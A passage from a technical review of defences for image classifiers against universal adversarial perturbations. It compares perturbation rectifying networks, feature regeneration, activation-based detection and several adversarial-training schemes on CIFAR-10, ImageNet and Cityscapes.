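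### The PRN under l2 and l-infinity

Akhtar and colleagues' main score, the defence rate, makes a defence look better than universal accuracy would. They add perturbations to a random half of the test images and divide the accuracy on this mixture by the accuracy on the same images when all are clean. Because half the images stay clean, even an undefended network scores well above 50%. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, measured 59.6% for CaffeNet and 69.1% for GoogLeNet with no defence.

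If a defence does not reduce accuracy on clean images, a score of r means that the network keeps a fraction 2r − 1 of its clean accuracy on perturbed images. A score of 95.2% then means that it keeps about 90% of its clean accuracy, and a score of 59.6% means that it keeps about 19%.

| Network | Tested on l2, trained on l2 | Tested on l2, trained on l-infinity | Tested on l-infinity, trained on l-infinity | Tested on l-infinity, trained on l2 |
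|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 97.4% | 97.5% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| CaffeNet | 96.4% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| VGG-F | 95.5% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 93.7% |

Changing the norm between training and testing lowered the score by at most 5.5 points, and in two cases raised it slightly. The drop was larger for some detectors. The GoogLeNet detector classified 98.5% of images correctly in the l-infinity test when trained on l-infinity, but only 81.3% when trained on l2.

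This transfer test is easier than it looks from the two radii. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. A perturbation at a corner of the l-infinity ball changes each value by 10, so its l2 norm is 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880, nearly twice the l2 limit of 2,000. But the 2017 algorithm takes short l2 steps, which need not end near a corner. The l-infinity perturbations in these experiments had average l2 norms of about 2,400 for GoogLeNet and 2,850 for the other two networks. The same algorithm produced both kinds of perturbation, using different projections, and their lengths differed by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. An attack that reached the corners would be a harder test. An l1 attack would be a different test, which Akhtar and colleagues did not run.

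Protection also carried over between networks with similar designs. In the l-infinity tests, a PRN trained on CaffeNet's perturbations scored 88.9% against VGG-F's, while one trained on GoogLeNet's scored 74.8%. The lower score corresponds to only about half of clean accuracy on the perturbed images.

### Repairing the most exposed channels

Borkar and colleagues moved the repair inside the classifier with a method called selective feature regeneration. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of responses, called a channel, and a universal perturbation disturbs some channels far more than others. The method repairs only the most disturbed channels.

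They find these channels from the weights alone. A response is a weighted sum of the inputs under the filter, so a perturbation r changes it by the sum of wⱼrⱼ. That sum can't exceed the total of the absolute weights multiplied by the largest entry of r:

largest change in the channel ≤ ‖W‖₁ · ‖r‖∞

The channels whose filters have the largest l1 norms therefore rank highest. To check the ranking, Borkar and colleagues removed the perturbation's effect from the top half of the channels in the first layer and left the rest perturbed. On 1,000 training images, CaffeNet's accuracy rose from 10% to 56%, compared with 58% on clean images. GoogLeNet rose from 25% to 68% and VGG-16 from 25% to 67%, also within about two points of their clean accuracy.

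The bound also holds for l1 and l2 perturbations, because both norms are at least as large as the l-infinity norm. But for l1 and l2 it is so loose that it can rank filters in the wrong order. The table compares a filter with nine weights of 0.1 to a filter with a single weight of 0.5 and zeros elsewhere. It gives the largest change in each filter's response that a perturbation of norm 10 can cause.

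| Norm of the perturbation | Nine weights of 0.1 | One weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 9 | 5 |
| l2 | 3 | 5 |
| l1 | 1 | 5 |

Ranking filters by the l1 norm of their weights marks the first filter as more exposed, which is correct only for l-infinity perturbations. The right measure is the l2 norm of the weights for l2 perturbations and the largest absolute weight for l1 perturbations. Borkar and colleagues used the l1 norm throughout.

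A regeneration unit is a stack of four small convolutional layers with a shortcut that adds the stack's input to its output. It repairs the top half of a layer's channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Borkar and colleagues put units in at most six layers and train them on clean and perturbed images with the classifier's usual loss, keeping all the original weights frozen.

Their 2,000 synthetic perturbations come from repeatedly mixing 25 real ones. Each step replaces the current vector v with αu + (1 − α)v, where u is a random real perturbation and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The mixing stops when the l2 norm of v exceeds the smallest l2 norm among the real perturbations. The same procedure would work for l1, l2 or l-infinity, because a weighted average of points in a norm ball stays in the ball.

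The next table uses the same kind of mixed score as before. The defences were trained only on l-infinity perturbations of radius 10, so the l2 columns measure how well they transfer to l2 perturbations.

| Network | No defence, l-infinity | PRN and detector, l-infinity | Feature regeneration, l-infinity | No defence, l2 | PRN and detector, l2 | Feature regeneration, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
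| CaffeNet | 59.6% | 95.2% | 97.6% | 67.7% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| VGG-F | 62.8% | 92.2% | 96.7% | 67.1% | 90.0% | 96.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.1% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 68.2% | 97.5% | 91.2% |
| VGG-16 | 68.1% | 69.0% | 96.3% | 69.7% | 83.5% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 98.2% | 70.9% | 86.8% | 92.6% |

ResNet-152 labelled 27.0% of l-infinity-perturbed images correctly without the defence and 76.1% with it, compared with 79% of clean images. The l2 results are weaker on the three larger networks. VGG-16 keeps about 93% of its clean accuracy on l-infinity-perturbed images but only about 75% on l2-perturbed ones. This is probably because the defence was trained on one norm, though the ranking may contribute. Oddly, the PRN barely helps VGG-16 against l-infinity perturbations, even though it was trained on that norm.

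Regeneration performed much better than the PRN outside the training conditions. On CaffeNet, raising the l-infinity radius from 10 to 15 cut the score of the PRN and detector from 95.2% to 60.4%, compared with 54.3% for the undefended network. Regeneration still scored 95.2% at that radius and 85.4% at radius 25, where the perturbation is visible.

Regeneration also scored highest against other attacks. Against the singular-vector attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets, CaffeNet scored 81.5% with no defence, 73.2% with the PRN and 91.4% with regeneration, so the PRN lowered the score. Against NAG, which trains a network to generate perturbations, the scores were 67.0%, 66.0% and 84.0%.

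Other groups have since retested regeneration, with mixed results. *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) reports that regeneration cut a ResNet classifier's average error rate under several image-wide universal attacks from 80.3% to 29.8%. The classifier already made errors on about a quarter of clean images, so the defence removed most of the errors the attacks had added. The most effective attack against the defence used Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture that requires no gradients and looks unlike the perturbations used in training.

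*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) retested regeneration against attacks that aim for one chosen wrong label. With regeneration, only 1.1% of perturbed images received that label, but the networks classified just 46.8% of them correctly. The paper estimates that the 2017 algorithm takes more than 40 minutes to compute one perturbation, so computing the 25 that regeneration needs would take nearly 17 hours for each new classifier.

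### Detecting abnormal activations

A perturbation that overrides the content of many different images has to produce a strong signal inside the network. Co and colleagues built a detector called HyperNeuron on this idea. It needs no universal perturbations for its baseline, only clean images:

1. Choose a hidden layer and run 50,000 clean training images through the network. For each image, average the responses in every channel of that layer.
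2. Record the mean and standard deviation of each channel's average over the clean images.
3. For a new image, count how many standard deviations each channel lies above its clean mean.
4. Average the highest of these values, and flag the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

Co and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images, but they used attacks to choose the layer, the statistic and the number of top channels to average.

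AUC measures how well HyperNeuron separates clean from perturbed images. It is the probability that a random perturbed image gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. On ResNet-50, HyperNeuron had an AUC of 0.95 against one gradient-based perturbation with an l-infinity radius of 8, which caused errors on 83.5% of images. Against five perturbations of radius 10, each aimed at a specific label, its AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99.

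A second copy of the detector targets adversarial patches, which are conspicuous shapes covering part of the image. It works on a later layer and uses standard deviations within channels. The defence rejects any image that either copy flags.

| | No defence | Detector for image-wide perturbations | Both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-wide perturbations that go unflagged and cause an error | 80.3% | 14.4% | 13.5% |
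| Patches that go unflagged and cause an error | 88.7% | 86.6% | 11.1% |
| Clean images accepted and correctly labelled | 76.1% | 73.6% | 72.9% |

These figures are hard to compare with those for the PRN or regeneration, because HyperNeuron rejects images instead of repairing them. If a sticker covers the lens, a camera system that relies on HyperNeuron may lose almost every frame. The operator at least learns of the attack, which Co and colleagues regard as the main advantage of detection. They tested image-wide attacks only under l-infinity limits, so the error rates for l1 and l2 perturbations are unknown.

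### The cost at inference

Of the papers introducing these defences, only HyperNeuron's reports the running time. ResNet-50 alone took 1.18 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, in batches of 64. Adding both detectors, which ran on the CPU, raised this to 2.04 milliseconds. The extra 0.86 milliseconds is small, but it increases classification time by 73%.

Akhtar and colleagues describe the PRN's layers but report no timings. If its blocks use 3-by-3 filters like its other layers, the PRN has only about 380,000 weights, but applying them at all 50,176 pixel positions requires about 19 billion multiplications per image. The PRN must process clean images too, because the detector needs its output before it can classify anything.

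*Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) replaces the PRN with a statistical test of whether an input looks more like a natural image or a natural image plus a perturbation. The test models small pieces of the image with a Gaussian distribution. It detected targeted perturbations more accurately than the PRN's detector and ran at least 100 times as fast.

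The computation that regeneration adds at inference depends on the number of units. GoogLeNet reached 97% restoration with two units. VGG-16 reached 91% with two and needed six to reach 96.2%, and adding more slightly lowered the score. Borkar and colleagues used at most six units partly to limit this computation, but they do not report how many milliseconds the units add.

### Attacks on classifier and defence together

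Nearly all the results so far come from perturbations computed for the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the added component can run the same algorithms on the whole system. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the PRN and classifier together are differentiable, so an attacker with both sets of weights can compute gradients through them. They propose keeping the PRN and detector secret. They add that stronger perturbations would be easier to detect, but they report no attack on the combined system.

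Borkar and colleagues attacked the perturbation rectifying network (PRN) using its gradients. The 2017 algorithm then reached a fooling ratio of 0.87 on CaffeNet at an l-infinity radius of 10, compared with 0.9 on the undefended network, so the PRN gave almost no protection once the attacker knew its weights. They tested the PRN without its detector, which might still have flagged the perturbed images. But flagging images is not enough if they then go through a PRN that cannot repair them. In the tests with larger radii, adding the detector improved the PRN's score by at most 0.1 points. The detector would help more if the operator rejected flagged images outright.

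Researchers working on per-input attacks had already seen detectors fail in this way. *REGroup* (2020), a paper on a different defence, lists several detection-only methods and notes that strong attacks defeated all of them. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) described adversarial training as the only known defence that strong attacks with full access to the model had not broken.

Co and colleagues tested HyperNeuron themselves against an informed attacker, using an adaptive attack that raises the classifier's loss while penalising any channel average that exceeds its clean mean. On average, it recovered 53% of the success that the ordinary attack had on an undefended network. They point out that the adaptive perturbation does less damage to an undefended network, so the attacker has to give up some universality to avoid detection. That is a benefit, but the 53% figure may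 understate what an attacker could achieve by tuning the balance between causing errors and avoiding detection, which the attack's formula fixes.

Regeneration has the best evidence against informed attackers. Borkar and colleagues argue that a real attacker may not know the defence in full. They tested partial knowledge by computing perturbations on one defended network and using them on another, and scores in these tests stayed between 88.9% and 96.3%. To defend against an attacker with full knowledge, they trained the units once, attacked the defended network, added the new perturbations to the training set, and trained the units again. The 2017 algorithm then reached a fooling ratio of only 0.42 on the defended CaffeNet after 600 passes over its images.

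That algorithm is a weak test because its updates can cancel one another. Mummadi and colleagues' batch version of PGD gives a more convincing result. Under this attack, a ResNet-152 whose regeneration units had been trained on perturbations from the same attack was 73.1% accurate, compared with 79% on clean images and 27.0% under attack without a defence. Both experiments used an l-infinity radius of 10, and Borkar and colleagues report no attack of this kind under l2 or l1.

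Repeatedly attacking the defended network and retraining the added units on the results is adversarial training limited to those units. Each round changes the system and requires new perturbations, so the advantage of a frozen classifier is lost. Mummadi and colleagues had trained the whole classifier against perturbations shared by groups of images and reported 72.7% under the same type of attack. Borkar and colleagues took that figure from the earlier paper because no public code was available, so the 0.4-point difference does not show which method is better.

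## Retraining on stored perturbations, then on perturbations shared by small groups (2017 to 2019)

Retraining the classifier itself does not increase the computation needed to classify an image, but the training perturbations must remain effective as the weights change. The earliest retraining defences occasionally computed strong perturbations and stored them for reuse. Shared adversarial training, which followed in late 2018, computes new, rougher perturbations for every batch.

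### Fine-tuning on a pool of ten perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the first attempt in their 2017 paper. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, then fine-tuned the network for five more passes over the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, chosen at random. They then computed a new perturbation, with an l-infinity norm of 10, against the fine-tuned network. The fooling ratio fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and the error rate on clean images rose slightly.

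In a second round, they computed ten new perturbations against the fine-tuned network and trained it for another five passes. The fooling ratio went back up to 80.0%. A conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives 79% after a third round, so thirty perturbations protected the network no better than the first ten had.

Mummadi and colleagues think the network probably overfits to the ten stored perturbations, so a new one can still fool it. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, see the same risk in any defence that rarely updates its perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already noticed some overfitting, which they reduced by rescaling each perturbation for every image to the smallest multiple that changed the predicted label.

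The problem also follows from the definition of universal risk. Every stored vector lies in the norm ball, so the average loss over the pool cannot exceed the loss under the worst vector in the ball. Training on the pool therefore reduces a lower bound on the universal risk. If none of the ten vectors changes the network's output, the pool loss equals the expected risk, but the universal risk may be no lower than before training.

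### Fictitious play

A second weakness of the repeated rounds was that each one replaced the pool, so nothing kept the network resistant to earlier perturbations. In *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) kept the perturbations from every round. They treated training as a game between an attacker and a classifier, and adapted fictitious play, a 1951 method for solving games.

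In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent will pick at random from all of their past moves, and chooses the best reply to that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who respond only to each other's last move keep cycling through the three moves. If they respond to the whole history, each player's overall record approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing alone.

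Let ℓ(f, δ) be the average loss of classifier f over the training images when every image carries δ, and let δ₀ = 0 stand for the clean data. The replies in round n are:

- attacker: δₙ maximises (1/n) [ ℓ(f₀, δ) + … + ℓ(fₙ₋₁, δ) ] over the norm ball
- classifier: fₙ minimises (1/n) [ ℓ(f, δ₀) + … + ℓ(f, δₙ₋₁) ]

At the end, the defence would choose one of the stored classifiers at random for each decision. A stored perturbation takes up no more memory than one image, but keeping every classifier ready for use soon becomes impractical. Pérolat and colleagues therefore train a single network to stand in for the mixture. Its loss is the average of the objectives that all the classifiers up to the current round would have had. The algorithm then has two steps, which it repeats:

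1. Train the network for several thousand steps on clean images and on images carrying the stored perturbations, weighted according to that average.
2. Compute a new universal perturbation against the current network by gradient ascent, and store it.

The averaging gives old perturbations more weight than new ones because the old ones appear in more of the past objectives. In the third round, the clean data have 71% of the weight, the first perturbation 21% and the second 8%. By the tenth round, the clean data have 36%, the first perturbation 18% and the newest less than 1%. The network therefore stays robust to old perturbations but adapts slowly to the latest one.

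The shortcut also weakens the link to game theory. The equilibrium result assumes exact best replies and a random mixture of classifiers. In the practical version, the attacker responds only to the current network, and neither side is guaranteed to find its best reply.

Pérolat and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with per-input adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images. They measured accuracy under the newest perturbation, which the network had not yet trained on, and published the results as curves.

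| Dataset | l-infinity radius | Result of fictitious play |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | The only method of the three that resisted the perturbation; clean accuracy slightly below ordinary training and above per-input training |
| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of images in 100 classes) | 8 | Accuracy under the perturbation almost as high as clean accuracy |
| ImageNet, with ResNet-50 | 24 | Robust to the perturbation, which showed that the method works on a large dataset |

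These tests are not very demanding, because the attack used the same solver that produced the training perturbations. The solver averages the signs of the individual gradients, which to first order raises the loss less than taking the sign of the average gradient.

### One perturbation for each group of images

Because a full universal perturbation takes too long to compute for every weight update, the shared adversarial training of Mummadi and colleagues settles for one that harms a small group of training images, whether or not it would work on any others. For a batch of d images, it does the following:

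1. Split the batch into d/s groups of s images each.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each group's average loss, from a random starting point, to find one δ for the group.
3. Add each δ to the images in its group, and update the weights on the perturbed images.

With s = 1, this is ordinary per-input adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 128 and group sizes of 1, 8 and 64, so the largest groups gave two perturbations per batch. The inner attack took four steps, each half the radius. To stop one image from dominating its group, Mummadi and colleagues cap the loss, as Shafahi and colleagues do, but at a lower value of about 1.61. Lowering the true label's probability below 20% therefore does not increase the capped loss.

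Sharing perturbations adds almost no computation, because the network has to process all d images at every step anyway and averaging their gradients takes little time. According to Metzen and colleagues, adversarial training with K attack steps takes K + 1 forward and backward passes per weight update, so the four-step version needs five times as many as ordinary training.

### Why larger groups give a tighter bound

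Mummadi and colleagues justify the method with a chain of inequalities. Let R(s) be the risk when the attacker must use one perturbation for each group of s images:

R(s) = average over groups of [ max over δ in the ball of the group's average loss ]

R(1) is the per-input risk. To compare R(s) with R(2s), take two groups of size s with average losses A(δ) and B(δ), and merge them. The attacker now has to use the same δ for both:

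max over δ of ½ [ A(δ) + B(δ) ] ≤ ½ max over δ of A(δ) + ½ max over δ of B(δ)

The right-hand side is at least as large because the attacker may choose a different vector for each half, and could still choose the same one twice. Merging groups can therefore only lower the risk. This gives

per-input risk = R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ R(d) ≥ universal risk

The last inequality holds because an attacker who chooses one perturbation per batch can always choose the worst universal one.

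Suppose that four images have two pixel values each, that the loss is linear with gradients (3, 1), (1, −2), (2, 2) and (−1, 2), and that the radius is 0.1. The table shows the largest average rise in loss that the attacker can cause when the groups consist of neighbouring images in this list.

| Norm | Groups of 1 | Groups of 2 | One group of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
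| l2 | 0.262 | 0.206 | 0.146 |
| l1 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

The proof works for any set of allowed perturbations, so the values fall from left to right under all three norms. The experiments used only l-infinity balls.

The proof assumes that each group of 2s images is the union of two groups of size s. It also assumes that the inner attack comes close to the true maximum, which is less certain with only four steps. If the attack falls well short, the training loss may be lower than R(s), or even lower than the universal risk, so a low training loss would be weak evidence of safety.

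In practice, Mummadi and colleagues also train on clean images. They minimise σR(s) + (1 − σ) × expected risk, where σ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of robustness. For σ below 1, this combines an upper bound on the universal risk with a lower bound, so the total need not be either an upper or a lower bound.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness by the smallest l-infinity radius, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, at which their attack causes errors on 75% of images. A larger radius means a more robust network. They find the smallest radius by binary search, repeating the attack at each radius they try. A better attack might succeed at a smaller radius, so the reported value is an upper limit on the true one.

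They started from a ResNet-20 with 93.25% clean accuracy and fine-tuned copies of it with different group sizes, training radii and values of σ.

| Group size s | Training radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Radius for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | – | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.3 | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| 64 | 14 | 0.7 | 89.94% | 44.1 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.7 | 85.70% | 45.1 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.7 | 78.75% | 54.0 |
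| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 89.70% | 38.1 |

Shared training raised the robustness radius from 14.9 to 22.7 with no loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 at about 90% accuracy. Its advantage is that it loses less clean accuracy at a given training radius. In the three rows with a training radius of 14, per-input training gave the most universal robustness but lowered clean accuracy by more than 14 points, compared with about three for groups of 64. To keep accuracy near 90%, per-input training had to use a much smaller radius, which reduced its robustness to 38.1. Mummadi and colleagues put the typical robustness gap between the two methods at about 5 when accuracy is equal.

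Individual values are noisy. With σ = 0.5, the per-input network trained at radius 22 scored 93.3, while those trained at 18 and 26 scored 55.8 and 63.8. Nothing in the method would explain such a peak, so the attack probably did badly on that network. The pattern across dozens of networks is better evidence than any single pair of them.

In the same experiments, Mummadi and colleagues tested versions of the two defences that use stored perturbations. They ran the 2017 method for five rounds with ten perturbations each. For fictitious play, they added one new perturbation in each of 45 epochs (passes over the training data). Every form of adversarial training, including the per-input form, gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than either of these defences. They also attacked the networks with the DeepFool-based algorithm at a fixed radius of 20, and groups of 64 again did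 best. This test matters because the networks had been trained against PGD, and a defence can overfit to one type of attack.

### Results on an ImageNet subset, and the cost

The larger experiment used 200 ImageNet classes at full resolution, with about 259,000 training images. The undefended network, a wide ResNet-50, had 77.57% clean accuracy, and a perturbation of radius 8.4 was enough to cause 75% errors. Shared training with groups of 32 raised that radius to about 15 with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also reached a radius of 25.64, about three times the undefended value, but clean accuracy then fell by about five points to 72.74%. Perturbations of radius 25.64 are clearly visible.

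The advantage over per-input training was smaller here. The per-input network with the closest accuracy, 71.84%, reached 23.9, so much of the threefold gain comes from adversarial training in general, and sharing perturbations adds a modest improvement.

Under a universal perturbation, the undefended network gave nearly every image the same wrong label, while the defended networks' wrong labels were spread over many classes. This suggests that adversarial training removed the single direction that had been pushing most images towards one class.

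On CIFAR-10, an epoch of shared training took 189 seconds, the same as per-input training. The 2017 method averaged 3,118 seconds per epoch, about 16 times as long, and fictitious play averaged 3,840 seconds, about 20 times as long.

The figure for fictitious play reflects the implementation by Mummadi and colleagues, who computed each perturbation with the slow DeepFool-based algorithm on the whole training set. Pérolat and colleagues used gradient ascent instead. For CIFAR-10, they list 20,000 attack steps on batches of 100 images for every 10,000 training steps on batches of 256. The attack therefore processes fewer images than the training does, and would at most roughly double the computation of ordinary training. With gradient ascent, fictitious play could need less computation per epoch than shared training, though it may need many more epochs.

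### Does per-input training stop universal perturbations?

Pérolat and colleagues found that per-input adversarial training gave no robustness to universal perturbations of radius 16 on CIFAR-10. Mummadi and colleagues called per-input training surprisingly effective on the same dataset, and Shafahi and colleagues' results also favour it. The three experiments differ in several ways.

| | Shafahi and colleagues | Mummadi and colleagues | Pérolat and colleagues |
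|---|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet | ResNet-20, fine-tuned after ordinary training | A VGG-style network |
| Radius in per-input training | 8 | 2 to 26 | Not stated |
| Universal attack | Gradient ascent on the average loss | 200 steps, 16 images per step | 20,000 steps, 100 images per step |
| Result | 86.1% accuracy at radius 8 | 75% errors only at radius 28 or more | No robustness at radius 16 |

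The ordering of the risks predicts the result of Shafahi and colleagues, but it covers universal perturbations only up to the training radius. If Pérolat and colleagues trained their baseline at a common radius such as 8, the baseline had no guarantee at 16. They attribute its failure to perturbations larger than is usual in work on per-input perturbations.

The radius is probably not the whole explanation, however. In the experiments of Mummadi and colleagues, even per-input training at radius 2 raised the radius at which universal perturbations caused 75% errors from 14.9 to at least 28. Robustness therefore extended far beyond the training radius, at least against their attack.

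That attack used only 200 steps of 16 images at each radius, or 3,200 image gradients, while Pérolat and colleagues used 2 million for each perturbation. Results on undefended networks also suggest that it was weak. Shafahi and colleagues caused errors on about 91% of images at radius 8, but Mummadi and colleagues needed a radius of 14.9 to reach 75%. The networks were different, so this is not proof, but Mummadi and colleagues probably overestimated the radii for both defended and undefended networks.

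The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Per-input training protects against universal perturbations up to its training radius if it succeeds against per-input attacks at that radius. How far the protection extends beyond that radius depends on the network and the strength of the attack, and nobody has run the attack of Pérolat and colleagues on the networks of Mummadi and colleagues. The comparison between group sizes is more reliable than the absolute radii, because every network was tested with the same attack.

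Later work on adversarial patches gives another reason to distrust the absolute figures, because measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack. Metzen, who had worked on shared adversarial training, and his co-authors tested networks trained with shared and per-input patches against universal patches covering about 14% of an image. Their attacks ran for 2,500 steps, with many step sizes and several kinds of starting point. Both kinds of network had 6% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 2% for ordinary training. The network trained with shared patches kept 33% accuracy against patches carried over from earlier training epochs, but only 7% against new ones from a random start. A patch can change its pixels without limit, so these accuracies do not carry over to small l-infinity perturbations.

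### Universal against per-input robustness on street scenes

If shared training protects clean accuracy by preparing for a weaker attacker, it should do worse against a per-input attacker. Mummadi and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in which the network labels every pixel as road, pedestrian, building and so on. The attacker tried to make the network output the labels of one fixed street scene for every image, and succeeded if 95% of the pixels matched that scene.

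They fine-tuned one copy of the network with per-input training at radius 8 and another with shared training at radius 30, using groups of five images. They chose these settings so that both networks performed about equally well on clean images. Both scored around 45% on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, down from 49.3% before fine-tuning. The table gives the l-infinity radius at which each attack succeeded.

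| Attack | Undefended | Per-input training | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input, aimed at the fixed scene | About 3 | 11 | 5.9 |
| Universal, aimed at the fixed scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, causing any errors | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |

Compared with per-input training, shared training nearly doubled the radius a universal attacker needed but roughly halved the radius a per-input attacker needed. The two networks differed in training radius as well as group size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing. The comparison is still useful to a defender choosing between the methods, because both networks lost the same amount of clean performance. The universal results come from only 16 test images, but the differences are large.

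According to Mummadi and colleagues, the trade-off arises because a universal attacker cannot erase the features of an image it does not know. The attacker must instead strengthen the patterns it adds, and at radius 111.7 the target scene dominates the picture.

The same reasoning applies to groups, even though the attacker knows every image in them. A change that cancels an edge in one photograph draws a false edge in the other four. As groups grow, erasing features helps the attacker less, so the perturbations increasingly consist of added patterns. A network trained on them learns to ignore added patterns but rarely sees images with missing features, which leaves it more vulnerable to an attacker who can see each image before choosing a perturbation.

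## Training against one running perturbation (2018 to 2021)

Shared adversarial training discards its perturbations after each weight update and starts the next search from a random point. The universal adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time, keeps one perturbation δ throughout training and improves it by one step on each batch of images. Pérolat and colleagues had considered direct training on universal perturbations infeasible because each weight update would need a new perturbation built from scratch over many iterations. Starting from scratch is unnecessary if the δ from the last update is still nearly strong enough for the next one.

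### One weight update, one ascent step

The method works directly on the universal min-max problem, with a single δ for all images. For each batch it does the following:

1. Add the current δ to every image in the batch, and move the weights one step in the direction that lowers the average loss.
2. With the new weights, compute the gradient of the average loss on the same perturbed images with respect to δ.
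3. Replace δ by δ + ε·sign(gradient), which is the steepest-ascent step under l-infinity, and project the result back onto the ball.

Each new batch starts with a δ shaped by earlier batches, so the perturbation has to work on images that were not used in its latest update. A real universal attack must also work on such images, but a shared perturbation does not have to.

Universal adversarial training has weaker theoretical support than shared training, which lowers an upper bound on the universal risk if its inner attack is good. Universal adversarial training lowers the loss under one vector in the ball, and that loss is only a lower bound on the universal risk, as it was for stored perturbations. The method can only succeed if the running δ stays close to the worst vector for the current weights.

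On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained for 80,000 batches of 128 images, or about 205 passes over the training set, with an l-infinity radius of 8/255. δ therefore changed 80,000 times, whereas three rounds of the 2017 method produced thirty perturbations.

They tried three rules for step 3: the sign rule above, Adam, and a plain gradient step. To compare them, they plotted the network's accuracy just before and just after each change to δ, so a larger drop meant a more damaging step. The sign rule gave the largest drop, and the plain gradient step gave no visible drop. If the changes to δ do no damage, the method reduces to ordinary training, and the networks trained with the plain gradient step were indeed relatively vulnerable.

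### What a full step does to each coordinate

The step in the sign rule is as long as the radius of the ball, whereas PGD normally takes several shorter steps. If δ starts at zero, the first step moves each coordinate with a nonzero gradient to ε or −ε. A coordinate at ε stays there if its next gradient is positive, because clipping returns it from 2ε to ε. If the gradient is negative, the coordinate moves to 0, and a second negative gradient moves it to −ε. A zero gradient leaves a coordinate unchanged, so every coordinate is always −ε, 0 or ε.

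| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| Coordinate after the step | ε | ε | 0 | −ε | −ε | 0 |

Two consecutive updates with the same sign determine a coordinate's value regardless of earlier updates, so the running perturbation depends mainly on recent batches. It can change to its exact opposite in two batches, whereas steps of ε/10 would need twenty.

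Because δ has a short memory, it also averages over few batches. Suppose that, in a given coordinate, each batch's gradient has the same sign as the gradient over the whole training set with probability 3/4, independently of the other batches. In the long run, that coordinate of δ spends 9/13 of its time at the correct end of its range, 3/13 at zero and 1/13 at the wrong end. It achieves about 62% of the largest possible first-order gain, compared with 50% for a δ rebuilt from zero with one sign step on every batch. Smaller steps would average over more batches and do better against fixed weights, but they would adapt more slowly as the weights change.

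Training this way never includes a perturbation with a coordinate at, say, ε/2. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) raised this as a possible danger in per-input training. They studied FGSM (fast gradient sign method) training, which takes a single sign step per image. When that step started from zero and had the full size ε, the trained network had 0.00% accuracy under PGD. They suspected that the network had adapted to perturbations whose entries are only 0 or ±ε.

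Later evidence counts against that explanation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) modified PGD training so that every coordinate of the perturbation ended at −ε or ε. Accuracy under per-input attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. A result from Wong and colleagues also counts against the explanation. They retested "free" adversarial training, a per-input method that Shafahi and colleagues developed from their universal one. As Wong and colleagues write the algorithm, the perturbation starts at zero and changes in full steps, so each coordinate is limited to the same three values, yet the network kept 46.18% accuracy under PGD.

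Unlike the failed version, free training carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next. When Wong and colleagues made only that change to one-step training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 42.37%. Universal adversarial training also carries its perturbation over, so the three-valued δ is probably not a serious weakness, though nobody has run these tests on universal perturbations.

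### Both gradients from one backward pass

The alternating method runs a forward and backward pass twice for each batch, once to update the weights and once to update δ, so it takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. The second run mostly repeats the first, because computing the weight gradients already requires backpropagating the error from the output to the first layer. Continuing through that layer to the input gives the gradient with respect to the image, which is also the gradient with respect to δ.

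Shafahi and colleagues' faster version computes both gradients in one backward pass, then updates the weights and δ together. This adds almost no computation to ordinary training. They justify the simultaneous update by arguing that a universal perturbation depends little on individual images, so the order of the updates should matter little.

The two versions differ only in that the alternating method computes the gradient for δ from the new weights, while the one that needs less computation uses the weights from before the update. That update was designed to lower the loss under the current δ, so the latter method moves δ towards weaknesses that the update may have just partly fixed.

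### Results on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues attacked each trained network with new universal perturbations of radius 8, computed with their own gradient solver. All the networks in the table are wide residual networks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-input, one sign step | 91.42% | 51.0% |
| Per-input, seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% |
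| Universal, alternating, sign rule | 93.50% | 91.8% |
| Universal, alternating, Adam | 94.28% | 91.6% |
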